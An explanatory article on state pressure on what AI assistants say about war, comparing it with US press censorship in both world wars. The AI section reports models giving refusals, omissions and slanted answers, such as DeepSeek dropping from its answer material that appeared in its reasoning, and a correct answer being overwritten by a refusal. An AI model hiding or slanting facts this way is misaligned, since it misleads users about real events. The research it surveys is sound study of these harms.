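# Wartime press censorship and state pressure on what AI assistants say about war

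## How a state can reach what an AI assistant says

Wartime censorship is a government's control over what the public learns about a war. Governments have censored newspapers, radio and television through measures ranging from polite requests to prison sentences. A newer source of war news is the AI assistant, a chatbot or voice assistant that answers questions using a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text of its own. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves, and the output is the text, speech or image the user receives. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could misuse the methods that make models safe, cites a survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI, mostly to look things up, rose from 18% to 34% of respondents between 2024 and 2025. States that wanted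 to control newspapers' accounts of a war may also want to control those of AI assistants. Would they press developers to change what assistants say, and what would resistance look like?

Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in March 2022, and the Russian government has maintained ever since that Ukraine staged the scene. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six AI assistants whether Ukraine staged the massacre, along with six other questions about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The four American assistants answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek, from China, was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's terms in 29% of its Russian answers (two of seven). Samokhodskyi told Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, that Alice, the assistant of the Russian firm Yandex, produced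 a correct answer to the Bucha question in English and then overwrote it with a refusal. The sample is tiny, but the overwritten answer was captured on video.

A government that wants to shape what an AI assistant says about war may be seeking operational secrecy or opinion control. Operational secrecy means withholding facts an enemy could use, such as troop or ship movements. The American wartime code of 1942, for example, asked editors not to print where ships were. Opinion control means suppressing or requiring views and accounts of a war, whatever their military value. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the Russian president's Human Rights Council, complained that two voice assistants would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). This was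 a demand for opinion control, since no enemy could use either answer. The technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov added that "a child should have only one answer". Some facts, such as casualty figures, can fall under both headings, so a government can present opinion control as operational secrecy.

### Where an answer can change

The earliest point at which a state can intervene is the training data. A model learns from text that the developer has collected, mostly from the web, and it cannot report what the developer left out unless somebody supplies it later. Developers already make such choices about the war in Ukraine. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model, reports that its developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training text because Russian law suppresses the other side of many topics. Removing text at this stage has the deepest effect but is also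 the most expensive option, because the model must be trained again from the start. An order given in the first week of a war would therefore reach users only with the next model. Users have almost no way to notice the omission, except perhaps through errors. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, an article on Russian plans to regulate AI, points out that a model tends to fill a gap in its data with plausible invention.

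A state can also influence training data without contacting the developer, by filling the web with its own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of an open training dataset for passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13b, a small open model, on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model had been trained on little Chinese text, so the same additional training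 would probably shift a large commercial model's answers less.

Independent outlets, meanwhile, are withdrawing from web crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) sorted the state-media pages in English crawls by whether the government controls the outlet's editorial line. The government-controlled share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the last jump came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking the crawlers. State media of all kinds made up well under 1% of the English crawls, but the share can be much higher in smaller languages, at 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

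The next stage is fine-tuning, further training that teaches a model which kinds of answer to give. People rate sample answers, or the developer writes guidelines, and the training makes approved kinds of answer more likely. This costs far less than training a new model, but it still takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the output. The change persists, although Ball and Hackemann note that others can train it away or get round it with carefully worded prompts. A user may detect the change by switching languages. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, but refused in Chinese on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

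One way to change what an assistant says is to edit its system prompt, a text that users normally do not see, in which the developer sets out the assistant's role and limits. Every conversation starts from this text, and rewriting it costs next to nothing and takes effect at once. In May 2025 an edit to the system prompt of Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and a picture of a dog. xAI called the edit unauthorised, reversed it and began to publish its prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Users noticed because the edit was clumsy. An instruction to call a disputed province by one name only would be much harder to spot. Publishing prompts helps up to a point, but The Decoder also reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Donald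 Trump had softened while, by xAI's account, the prompt had not changed.

Many assistants also search the web and base their answers on what they find. A developer can bar or favour sources with a short list, and a state can influence the results from outside by publishing in volume. Both methods take effect about as fast as the search index updates. Li and colleagues tested the influence of sources by asking four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and giving them articles from the claimants' state media. Answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media the model had retrieved, most strongly when the articles were in English and so meant for foreigners. Combining the media of all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with the reference, which came from Wikipedia. The models were old and included GPT-4o, so the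 size of the effect today is uncertain. Users can notice slanted retrieval if the assistant lists its sources and they read the list. Sometimes they can also notice it from the searches themselves. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that users saw Grok 4 look up Musk's opinions before answering, and that xAI added a line to the system prompt to stop it.

The output filter comes last. It is separate software that blocks or replaces an answer after the model has written it. T-invariant explains that Russian developers rely on it because the list of forbidden people and organisations keeps growing, and updating a filter is fast and cheap, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. Filtering is crude and is the method users are most likely to notice, as with the answer that vanished from Alice's screen.

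### Hard and soft censorship

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls an outright refusal hard censorship, and an answer that leaves out or plays down key facts soft censorship. The paper uses both terms without assuming intent, since an outsider can rarely establish it. The study covered 156,486 answers about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. An error message, or the same stock sentence in reply to different questions, suggests that a filter blocked the answer, while a refusal worded afresh each time suggests fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, because it picks its words at random from the likely ones.

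Soft censorship is harder to measure because researchers must decide what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention an accusation or a merit that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. Most of the models were Western, so the method may overstate omissions by the others. It still showed that Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese firm Baidu, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but left out a lot in its answers, which a count of refusals would miss. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined such omissions more directly in DeepSeek, which displays its reasoning before its answer. DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but on sensitive prompts its final answers left out material that had appeared in its reasoning.

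Refusals may be giving way to slanted answers. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to models in Alibaba's Qwen family and found that one model refused four in April 2025, while its February 2026 successors refused none. Over the same period, the slant toward the Communist Party's account rose from 4.83 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. An automated judge gave those scores, and it flagged political evasion more readily than human raters did, but the answers did not become neutral when the refusals stopped.

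### Forms of pressure

Officials can seek any of these changes with varying force. The mildest form is a request, in which an official phones the company or sends a list, and the company may decline without penalty, at least on paper. A public threat goes further because the official states what may happen if the company does not comply. Respublica reported that in 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, threatened to have Yandex designated a "foreign agent" after its model avoided questions about Ukraine. Informal official pressure on a private company to change what it carries or says is called jawboning, and it often leaves no written order for a court to examine.

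Governments and armies that buy AI models can write into the contract what the model must or must not do. The developer can refuse, but it then loses the sale. As written, such a term governs only the state's own use, but it could spill over to the public if the developer would rather maintain one version than two. Ball and Hackemann expect strict national laws to spill over in a similar way, since fine-tuning a separate model for each region is expensive.

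Legal compulsion, meaning a duty backed by fines, prison, loss of a licence or blocking, begins with licence conditions, which let the state decide whether a product may be offered on its market. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Chinese rules of August 2023, which require services able to sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator reportedly expects each developer to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. A licensing authority also has time to influence the parts of the system that take longer to change. During a campaign in 2025, one Chinese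 firm changed how it gathered web data and others refined their filters. An official who wants a different answer by the next day can only have the instructions, the list of sources or the filter changed.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while GPT-4o never refused. The gap narrowed on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious generally. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. This is consistent with the licence increasing refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu say that their comparison cannot establish the cause.

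The heaviest form of state pressure is a law with penalties. A Russian draft law, which may take effect in September 2027 according to T-invariant, would make developers liable for unlawful output if they knew or should have known that it was possible, but would excuse those who took "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. It would also forbid users to circumvent a model's controls. Developers cannot foresee every answer, so having to prove that they took such measures gives them good reason to block too much. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models from China. The models refused some plain criticism of the government as well as requests for help in organising crowds, even though they could tell the two apart. The experiments do not establish whether regulation was the reason.

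### How an assistant differs from a newspaper

A press censor has many newsrooms to watch, and each editor can decide differently. An AI developer may serve hundreds of millions of people from a handful of models, and a new instruction or filter applies to every user from their next question. The reach of a change depends on where the developer makes it. A filter affects only one service, as Liu and colleagues observe, while a limit in the weights is present in every copy of the model. This can also work against the state, because once a developer has released weights publicly, a later order to the developer does not change the copies other people already have.

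An assistant answers each user privately and may give two people different answers to the same question, whereas a newspaper prints one text for all its readers. *Stochastic lies*, an early audit of three chatbots on Russian disinformation about Ukraine, found that their outputs varied. When Russia Matters put the same questions to several rival assistants, all called the conflict a war, but they disagreed about who was responsible for its continuing. Liu and colleagues note that refusals are harder to monitor than deleted posts, which researchers can find and count, because only the person who asked sees a refusal. Restrictions on assistants also affect work that no press censor touched, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet.

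Newspapers under censorship sometimes left a blank column where the censor had cut text, so readers knew something had been removed. An AI assistant's answer shows no such gap, so an outsider has to ask many times, in more than one language, and compare the answers to detect an omission. Pan and Xu ran each question in 100 separate conversations. Frank's first test, with eight prompts per model, suggested that one version of DeepSeek censored Chinese topics more often than matching Western ones, by 75 percentage points, but the difference disappeared with 32 prompts.

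## The United States, 1917 to 1918: guidelines backed by prosecution

The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 and soon had two systems for controlling what the press printed. One was a list of requests to editors to keep military facts out of their papers. It served operational secrecy and carried no penalty. The other was a set of criminal and postal laws, which officials used mainly against people who opposed the war. These laws served to control opinion, although their defenders described them as protection for the army.

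President Woodrow Wilson's three-sentence order of 14 April, *Committee on Public Information* (1917), put the secretaries of State, War and the Navy on a new committee and made the journalist George Creel its chairman. Most of the committee's work was publicity for the war, but in late May it also sent press rules to every daily paper in the country. *For Guidance of the Press*, a news report in Utah Digital Newspapers, lists what editors were to leave out, including the positions of warships, the departure of merchant ships, minefields, coastal guns, troop trains and work in dry docks. A few items had less to do with the enemy, such as threats against the president's life and the activities of the secret police. Nothing on the list concerned opinions about the war. The rules were a voluntary code, which carried no legal penalty of its own, and no law gave the committee power to censor.

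Creel (1920) explained in *The “Censorship” Bugbear* that he had opposed a censorship law because it would have been costly and hard to enforce, and because families with soldiers abroad would have suspected officials of hiding bad news. He also thought such laws always ended up working against "the weak and the powerless", while the great dailies escaped. He was defending his own record, but the Post Office's actions during the war support his last point.

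### The clause that Congress refused

Wilson also wanted a law. Under the press section of his administration's espionage bill, anyone who published something the president considered useful to the enemy could be imprisoned for ten years, according to Baker (2023) in *The Abuse of Civil Liberties in World War I*. The newspaper industry fought the section, and the roll calls in Voteview, a database of votes in Congress, were close. On 4 May the House of Representatives voted 191 to 185 for a version limited to defence information that might help the enemy, with an exception concerning government policies. The Senate struck out its own version on 12 May by 39 votes to 38, and refused to revive it two days later.

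Wilson still pressed for the power, calling it "absolutely necessary to the public safety" in a letter of 22 May, which the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Wartime Censorship of the Press* reproduces. He wrote that most papers would keep quiet out of patriotism, but a few could not be relied on. House and Senate negotiators then offered a milder text with jury trials. On 31 May the House rejected that too, by 184 to 144 in Voteview's count.

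Congress refused the section that would have censored military information, but the Espionage Act it passed on 15 June 1917 reached much further into opinion. The act made it a crime in wartime to make false statements with intent to hinder the armed forces or help the enemy, to cause "insubordination, disloyalty, mutiny, or refusal of duty" in the forces, or to obstruct recruitment. These offences were worded loosely enough that prosecutors could apply them to an editorial, and they carried a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The act also punished people who passed on information about troop and ship movements, but only if they meant the enemy to have it.

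Another title of the act declared anything that violated the act "nonmailable", so the Post Office could refuse to carry it. Judge Rogers (1917) recalled in *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten* that an early draft had barred all "seditious, anarchistic or treasonable" matter from the mail, and that the Senate had removed those words as too vague. Removing them made little difference in practice.

### Control through the mails

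Creel soon handed the censor's job to Postmaster General Albert Burleson, according to O'Toole (2018), although Creel's committee still helped approve films and books. Small papers and magazines could not reach subscribers without the mail, which made the Post Office what Baker calls a choke point.

Local postmasters sent suspect issues to Washington, where the department's lawyers decided whether the law allowed them in the mail. A ruling against one issue also delayed later issues. The American Socialist, a Chicago weekly, told its readers in July 1917 that the department had condemned its 16 June issue two weeks after delivering it. The paper said the department was now holding every later issue until Washington had examined it. We Never Forget's *The American Socialist Banned From the Mails, Issues Statement to Readers* reprints the notice.

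Burleson could also do more damage by withdrawing a newspaper's subsidised second-class postal rate. The next cheapest rate had until recently been 8 to 15 times as high. Under an 1879 law, a paper qualified for the second-class rate only if it was "regularly issued at stated intervals". Burleson told a senator in August 1917 that his department did not regard a publication as regularly issued if any issue contained nonmailable matter. A paper with one banned issue could thus lose the cheap rate on all its later issues, even those that broke no law. Justice Louis Brandeis, in a dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court in 1921, called this reasoning "obviously unsound" because the rule concerned a paper's schedule, not its content. By 1918 the government had denied mailing privileges to 74 newspapers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Espionage Act of 1917 (1917)*.

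Publishers often could not find out what they had done wrong. The New York Call's *Burleson Notifies The Call To Appear for “Hearing”* (1917) reported that the paper received a notice at 4:30 one afternoon to appear in Washington the next day, and that the notice did not identify any offending article. The journalist John Reed wrote in The Masses (1917) that the department's solicitor, William Lamar, had refused to explain himself to another paper because it would then "manage to get around the law some way". Reed was an opponent repeating what he had heard, so the wording may be unreliable. An editor in that position has to guess what is banned and will probably leave out permitted material too, much as Russia's draft AI law would push developers to block too much.

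### The Masses

The Masses was a socialist monthly in New York that sold 20,000 to 25,000 copies. It brought its August 1917 issue to the post office on 3 July, and two days later the postmaster replied that the issue was unmailable. The magazine sued on 12 July. The government did not specify what it objected to until the hearing on 21 July, when it named four cartoons and four pieces of text. In one cartoon, businessmen studying war plans tell Congress to run along. Another, titled "Conscription", shows a young man chained to a cannon. A poem praises Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, two anarchists who had just been convicted of conspiring to stop men registering for the draft.

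Judge Learned Hand ruled for the magazine on 24 July. He accepted that the cartoons might stir up anger against the draft, but held that the act did not apply unless a writer told people that it was their duty or in their interest to resist the law. Otherwise, he reasoned, almost any political agitation against the war would be illegal. The victory had no practical effect because another judge, in Vermont, suspended the formal order on the day Hand was to sign it.

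The appeals court reversed Hand on 2 November. Rogers held that writing could obstruct recruitment if that was its "natural and reasonable effect" and its purpose, even if it never mentioned a duty to resist. He wrote of the "Conscription" cartoon, "Its voice is not the voice of patriotism". He added that in a doubtful case the courts should accept the Postmaster General's judgment. He also found no breach of the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech and a free press. He reasoned that the amendment forbade prior restraint, an order that bans publication in advance, whereas this law left the magazine free to print and to ship copies by rail. This argument made the exclusion of a whole issue from the mail look like a refusal of service rather than a ban on publication. American courts have since become much stricter about prior restraint.

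The department had meanwhile taken away the magazine's cheap postal rate. In a 1920 letter, reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Letter to President Woodrow Wilson*, the Post Office cited in its support a ruling of 14 September 1917 by another judge, Augustus Hand. Prosecutors also charged the editors and several contributors with conspiracy to cause disloyalty in the forces. The jury at their first trial, in April 1918, could not agree after three days, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Masses*. The final trial also ended in a hung jury, according to Princeton University's *1917* (2017). The magazine closed, although no jury ever found that it had committed a crime.

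### The Milwaukee Leader

The Leader was a socialist daily published since December 1911 (Wagner, *The Milwaukee Leader*, 2019). About 9,000 copies of each issue went out by second-class mail. The Post Office held a hearing on 22 September 1917 and withdrew the paper's second-class rate on 3 October, although no court had convicted the publisher of anything. Burleson relied partly on complaints from "good and loyal citizens", and the paper apparently never saw those complaints.

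Its challenge reached the Supreme Court in 1921, more than two years after the fighting ended, and failed. Justice John Clarke, writing for the majority, gave little weight to the "regularly issued" argument. He reasoned that an official who can grant a permit can also revoke it, and that the government could not keep a reader in every newspaper office to approve each issue. He found it reasonable to expect more disloyal articles after five months of them, and said the paper could "mend its ways" and apply again.

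Brandeis replied that the government could already check each issue, since every publisher had to give the postmaster a copy before mailing it. He put the extra postage at perhaps $150 a day, or about $180,000 by the time of the ruling, and called it a fine with no trial and no limit. He wrote that this power would make the Postmaster General "the universal censor of publications". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with him. Their objection applies to any permission that an official can withdraw without going to court, because losing it has the same effect as a ban.

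According to Clarke, the offending articles included attacks on the president as an autocrat. In April 1917, Wilson had promised a newspaper editor that he would not let the espionage law become "a shield against criticism" (*Woodrow Wilson to Arthur Brisbane*).

### Papers in foreign languages

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 6 October 1917 required publishers of foreign-language papers to give the local postmaster a full translation, under oath, of any item about the American government, any country in the war, or the war itself. They had to do this before distributing the paper, and to print a notice in English above each item saying that the translation had been filed. Breaking the rule could bring a year in prison. The U.S. Code preserves the section as *Print, newspaper or publication in foreign languages* (1994). The Abendschule, a German-language publication in St. Louis, carried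 such notices by the end of 1917, according to the Max Kade Institute's *The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917*.

Baker notes that many German-language papers could not afford the translations. The government could exempt a paper that it judged harmless to the war effort, and could cancel the exemption at any time. An editor with an exemption therefore had a strong financial reason to print nothing that would annoy the officials who had granted it.

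### Prosecutions and the Supreme Court

Sources differ on how many people the government prosecuted. Strassfeld, in *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*, counts over 2,000 cases and at least 1,055 convictions. DocsTeach, a National Archives teaching site, gives over 2,000 arrests and nearly 1,000 convictions. Some of the difference must arise because one counts cases and the other counts arrests, but the conviction rate is about half on either set of figures.

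Attorney General Thomas Gregory still found the law too weak. He complained that some judges read it narrowly and that angry communities then turned to violence. Congress responded with the Sedition Act of 16 May 1918, which the House approved by 292 votes to 1. The Act made it a crime in wartime to publish "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the armed forces, the flag or the uniform. It also let the Postmaster General return letters addressed to an offender, stamped as undeliverable. The law professor Zechariah Chafee, quoted by Baker, replied to Gregory's point about mobs that "incarceration for a period of twenty years seems a very queer kind of protection".

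The Supreme Court did not rule on any of this until the war was over. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919) it unanimously upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Philadelphia socialist whose leaflets urged men eligible for the draft to refuse to serve. Holmes wrote for the Court that in wartime Congress could punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of a harm it had the power to prevent. Baker points out that the test, despite its strict wording, stayed close to the older "bad tendency" doctrine, under which the state did not need to show that the words had led anyone to break the law. The Court soon upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, a former presidential candidate, for a speech in which he had taken care not to tell anyone to resist the draft. In *Freedom of Speech in Wartime*, Chafee (1919) objected that courts that reasoned this way punished words "long before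 there is any probability" of unlawful acts.

Later in 1919, in *Abrams v. United States*, the Court upheld the convictions of a group who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. This time Holmes dissented. He kept his test but, according to Salem Press's summary of the dissent, found that these defendants did not pose the danger that Schenck had. This was partly because Schenck had addressed men about to be drafted. But because Holmes and most of his colleagues reached opposite results with his test, it gave publishers little idea of what was safe to print.

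### How much of it was military

The government did have enemies at home. In 1915 it released a report on a $27 million German fund for operations that included sea raiders, detective work and foreign-language publications. Agents had targeted bridges and arms factories, and saboteurs blew up the Black Tom munitions depot in New York Harbor. Gregory argued that Germany was also waging "warfare by propaganda". The army depended on conscription, and officials feared that opponents of the war would persuade young men not to register, which could weaken the army as much as leaking a ship's sailing date.

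That is a serious argument about Schenck's leaflets, but it is much weaker for the rest of the record. Baker and Strassfeld both report that the Espionage Act prosecutions convicted no spies or saboteurs. None of the eight items in The Masses disclosed a military fact. The Post Office quoted more than fifty extracts from the Leader, and the closest to military news, in Clarke's account, is a claim that long trains were carrying soldiers who had gone insane away from the front. If such reports were false, as the government held, they gave the enemy nothing to use. The other articles called the war capitalist, the draft unconstitutional and Congress a rubber stamp. Two months before the act passed, the social reformer Jane Addams (1917) had warned in *Jane Addams et al. to Woodrow Wilson, April 16, 1917* that officials were already using censorship to prevent discussion and not to keep information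 from the enemy.

Two socialist publications are not a fair sample of everything the government suppressed. Few military secrets turn up in these cases also for a less sinister reason, which is that most editors seem to have followed Creel's rules and left few such disclosures to prosecute. If so, the requests protected operational secrecy fairly well without any penalty behind them, and the voluntary code of 1942 drew on that lesson as well as on lessons from this war's abuses.

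## The United States, 1942 to 1945: a voluntary code

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Espionage Act was still in force and the postmaster general could still take away a newspaper's cheap mailing rate. President Franklin Roosevelt could have gone back to the methods of 1917, but he asked newspapers and radio stations to censor themselves under written rules and put a newspaperman in charge. Thousands of violations happened by accident, but Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory*, a history based on the censors' own files, found that no print journalist and only one broadcaster knowingly defied the rules after learning the reasons for them.

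Roosevelt announced on 16 December 1941 that Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, would run press censorship, and he created the Office of Censorship by executive order three days later. Before accepting, Price had asked who his superior would be and whether press censorship would stay voluntary. He learned that he would answer only to the president, who did not want a compulsory system.

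### Compulsion at the border, requests at home

The order let Price censor, "in his absolute discretion", any message that crossed the country's borders by mail, cable or radio. This part of the system was compulsory. Examiners opened letters, listened to telephone calls and could stop either. Each week they monitored about 350,000 cables and telegrams and 25,000 calls. Peter Duffy wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that most of the office's 13,500 employees did this work, while the press and broadcasting divisions had 16 people each at the end of 1942.

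Price had no such power over what newspapers printed at home. He issued the Code of Wartime Practices for the American Press on 15 January 1942, with a separate version for radio. He received written authority for them only on 27 January, when Roosevelt told him by letter to coordinate the press and radio in "voluntarily withholding" military information. An editor who broke the code could expect a letter from Washington and, at worst, bad publicity. Only the Justice Department could prosecute, and only for a breach of the Espionage Act.

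Roosevelt was slow to accept that government agencies could only make requests under the code. Soon after Price took office, the president wanted him "to order" the New York Times to print nothing about Winston Churchill's coming visit. Price telephoned the paper, and the editors said they had no plans to publish the story yet. The army also misjudged its powers. A general in Washington State released a story about an officer's arrest for sedition on condition that the local paper kept the headline to one column, and the Associated Press passed the condition on to newspapers across the country. Price cancelled the condition and told editors, "No authority exists to order any restrictions of press headlines".

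Price's border powers sometimes gave his requests more force. Early in 1942 the March of Time newsreel planned to show an American tanker sinking. The navy objected, and Price worried that the pictures would discourage men from enlisting. According to Sweeney, the footage was cut after Price threatened to deny the film a lucrative export licence. Congress had granted the power over exports to stop secrets leaving the country, but Price used it to change what Americans saw in their cinemas, partly to protect morale.

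### What the code covered

Under the five-page press code, journalists were to ask themselves, "Is this information I would like to have if I were the enemy?" The code listed what to leave out under eight headings: troops, ships, aircraft, fortifications, war production, weather, photographs and maps, and a general group that included the president's travels. A newspaper could write about soldiers in a training camp but not about a unit's movements. It could mention a war plant that everyone in town could see, but not the plant's delivery dates or stocks of scarce materials. It could print only official weather forecasts, and only for its own state and up to four neighbouring ones.

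The code did not mention opinions or require stories to be true. In April 1942 Archibald MacLeish, who ran a government publicity office, suggested adding a clause on criticism. John Sorrells, Price's deputy, replied that nothing would be more likely to destroy voluntary censorship, and the idea went no further.

An editor could publish anything on the list if an "appropriate authority", meaning an official responsible for the subject, had released it. This spared Price from judging military questions himself. It also discouraged rumours, because a reporter needed an official source and the source had to take responsibility. Sweeney points out that officials could also use the rule to silence justified criticism of their own decisions. The rule did not stop officials from being careless, either. In June 1943 Congressman Andrew Jackson May revealed that the Japanese were setting their depth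 charges too shallow to hit American submarines. By one later estimate, the remark led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men, though nobody can be sure how many of the submarines Japan would have sunk anyway.

Before the code, editors had received separate requests from the army, the navy and the White House. Under the code, they could call one office at any hour. By the end of 1942 its press staff were answering 50 to 60 inquiries a day. Price also encouraged journalists to complain about other agencies. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) said station managers were "at liberty to appeal at once" if anyone made an unreasonable request. That revision also made the office an appropriate authority for material of every kind, according to a wartime news report reposted in *America at war! (1941–)*. An editor whom the navy had refused could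 then ask Price.

The office enforced the code mostly by letter. It also recruited 40 volunteer editors, whom Price called "missionaries", to explain the rules to small newspapers. One of them, the Wisconsin publisher Don Anderson, read his state's rural weeklies and telephoned the offenders. Results were still uneven because each editor decided alone what the code meant. The Buffalo Courier-Express dropped a story about radar at the censors' request, but its rival then printed a similar one without consulting them. The Courier-Express's editor complained that "the paper that plays the game according to the rules" had lost out again.

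Price revised the code four times. The last edition, the Office of Censorship's *Code of wartime practices for American press and radio* (1945), merged the press and radio rules in May 1945, after Germany's surrender.

### Radio stations and their licences

Every radio station needed a licence, which the Federal Communications Commission could revoke or refuse to renew. A 1934 law also let the president take over stations in an emergency, and many owners expected Roosevelt to do it.

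In May 1942 Attorney General Francis Biddle advised that Price's power over messages crossing the border also covered domestic broadcasts, because these could reach listeners abroad. Price had asked only about small radiotelegraph companies, which sent messages to ships and oil crews, and he did not want control of domestic stations. He told his advisory board that full control would take a large staff of trained censors, leave the public badly informed and make people suspect that the government was hiding military blunders. He also predicted that the stations "never would be returned to private hands". In his notes Price called Biddle's opinion a "club in the closet", and the board agreed to keep it secret and leave the stations alone.

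The radio code was stricter than the press code. Until October 1943, stations could not mention even ordinary weather without official approval, in case a submarine crew was listening. If rain stopped a baseball game, the announcer could say that the game was off but not why. Stations also gave up street interviews and musical requests, which an enemy agent might have used to send a coded message.

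Two of the rules went beyond operational secrecy. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942) asked stations to avoid dramas that tried to "portray the horrors of war". The 1943 edition said that the office had a duty to remove foreign-language broadcasters who endangered the war effort, and that it would consider evidence of their sympathy with enemy governments. Duffy writes that Price could not dismiss anyone himself, but he persuaded one station manager to dismiss a German-language broadcaster. Stations depended on federal licences, so managers had little reason to find out whether such a request was an order.

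### The Midway story

On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the Chicago Tribune reported that the navy had known the strength of the Japanese fleet several days before the fighting. A careful reader could guess from this that American codebreakers were reading Japanese naval messages. If Japan had changed its codes, the navy would have lost one of its greatest advantages.

The Tribune had not shown the story to the censors. Its Washington bureau chief thought the story complied with the code, and Duffy concludes that he was right, because the code did not cover enemy ships in enemy waters. According to a memorandum in the FBI's *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago Tribune and Other Papers Concerning Midway Battle* (1942), the head of the press division, Nathaniel Howard, had some doubts when he first read the story, but after hearing the paper's side he decided that it was "such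 a borderline case that no action should be taken". The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had not broken a promise to the navy either. War correspondents normally agreed in writing to submit their stories to military censors. Navy officials in Hawaii first said that Johnston had signed such an agreement, then admitted that he had signed only a release covering injuries.

Price's office closed the gap quickly. It sent radio stations a warning on 8 June, and the revised code later that month covered enemy ships "in any waters". In a letter about the change, Price told another official that the official's suggestion might mean "crossing the bridge from voluntary to involuntary censorship", in which case the whole code would have to take a different form.

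The Justice Department took the case against the Tribune to a grand jury anyway that summer, under the Espionage Act. Roosevelt's dislike of the paper may have played a part, since Price recalled that the president did nothing to discourage aides who wanted to punish it. The jury refused to indict after navy officials did not testify for fear of revealing more secrets. Japan seems not to have noticed the story.

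The case suggests that criminal law protects the most sensitive secrets poorly, because prosecutors may have to reveal a secret to prove that a newspaper published it. The government depended on editors to check with the censors before publishing, and the Tribune usually did. It submitted 56 stories to them between April and June 1942, more than any other newspaper.

### Silence on atomic research

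Price did not learn of the atomic bomb project until March 1943. Later that year his office sent editors and broadcasters a confidential note asking them to publish nothing about war experiments with atomic energy, fission, cyclotrons or heavy water. The note also named nine chemical elements, most of them included to hide the importance of uranium. The radio code of December 1943 lists uranium among strategic materials, between natural rubber and chromium.

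The note was risky because the office sent such requests to about 20,000 news organisations, alerting thousands of people to a subject most of them had never considered. Nearly all of them kept quiet. The columnist Drew Pearson, who published almost every other secret he found, knew about the bomb for months and did not reveal it.

The code had some serious lapses. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press described a secret town in New Mexico run by a "2nd Einstein", the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The project's managers considered having the reporter drafted into the army, a punishment that had no basis in the code. In August 1944 the Mutual radio network broadcast a remark about an atom-splitting weapon in Washington State, and the censors asked for all recordings to be destroyed. Neither report seems to have helped Germany or Japan. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb from spies inside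 the project, which a press code could not have prevented.

This silence protected a real military secret, but it also denied the public a say in whether the country should build such a weapon or use it on a city. It also affected the first accounts of the bomb. In the spring of 1945 the project took on William Laurence, a science reporter at the New York Times, as its press officer. Much of what Americans first read about the bomb therefore came from a journalist working for its makers.

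### The balloon bombs

Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released about 9,000 balloons carrying small bombs, which high-altitude winds blew across the Pacific. A few hundred are known to have reached North America. In January 1945, after a few reports had appeared, the Office of Censorship asked the press and radio to say nothing more about the balloons. The military reason was strong, because the Japanese could not see where the balloons came down and American news reports were their best way to find out whether the attack was working. Japan stopped the launches in April, after bombing had disrupted its hydrogen supply and its commanders had heard almost nothing to suggest that the balloons were doing damage.

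On 5 May 1945, five children and Elsie Mitchell, a minister's wife, found one of the balloons on an outing near Bly, Oregon. Its bomb exploded and killed all six. Newspapers had not been free to warn them about the balloons, and at first could not report what had caused the explosion. Later that month the government lifted the restriction and told the public to stay away from such objects.

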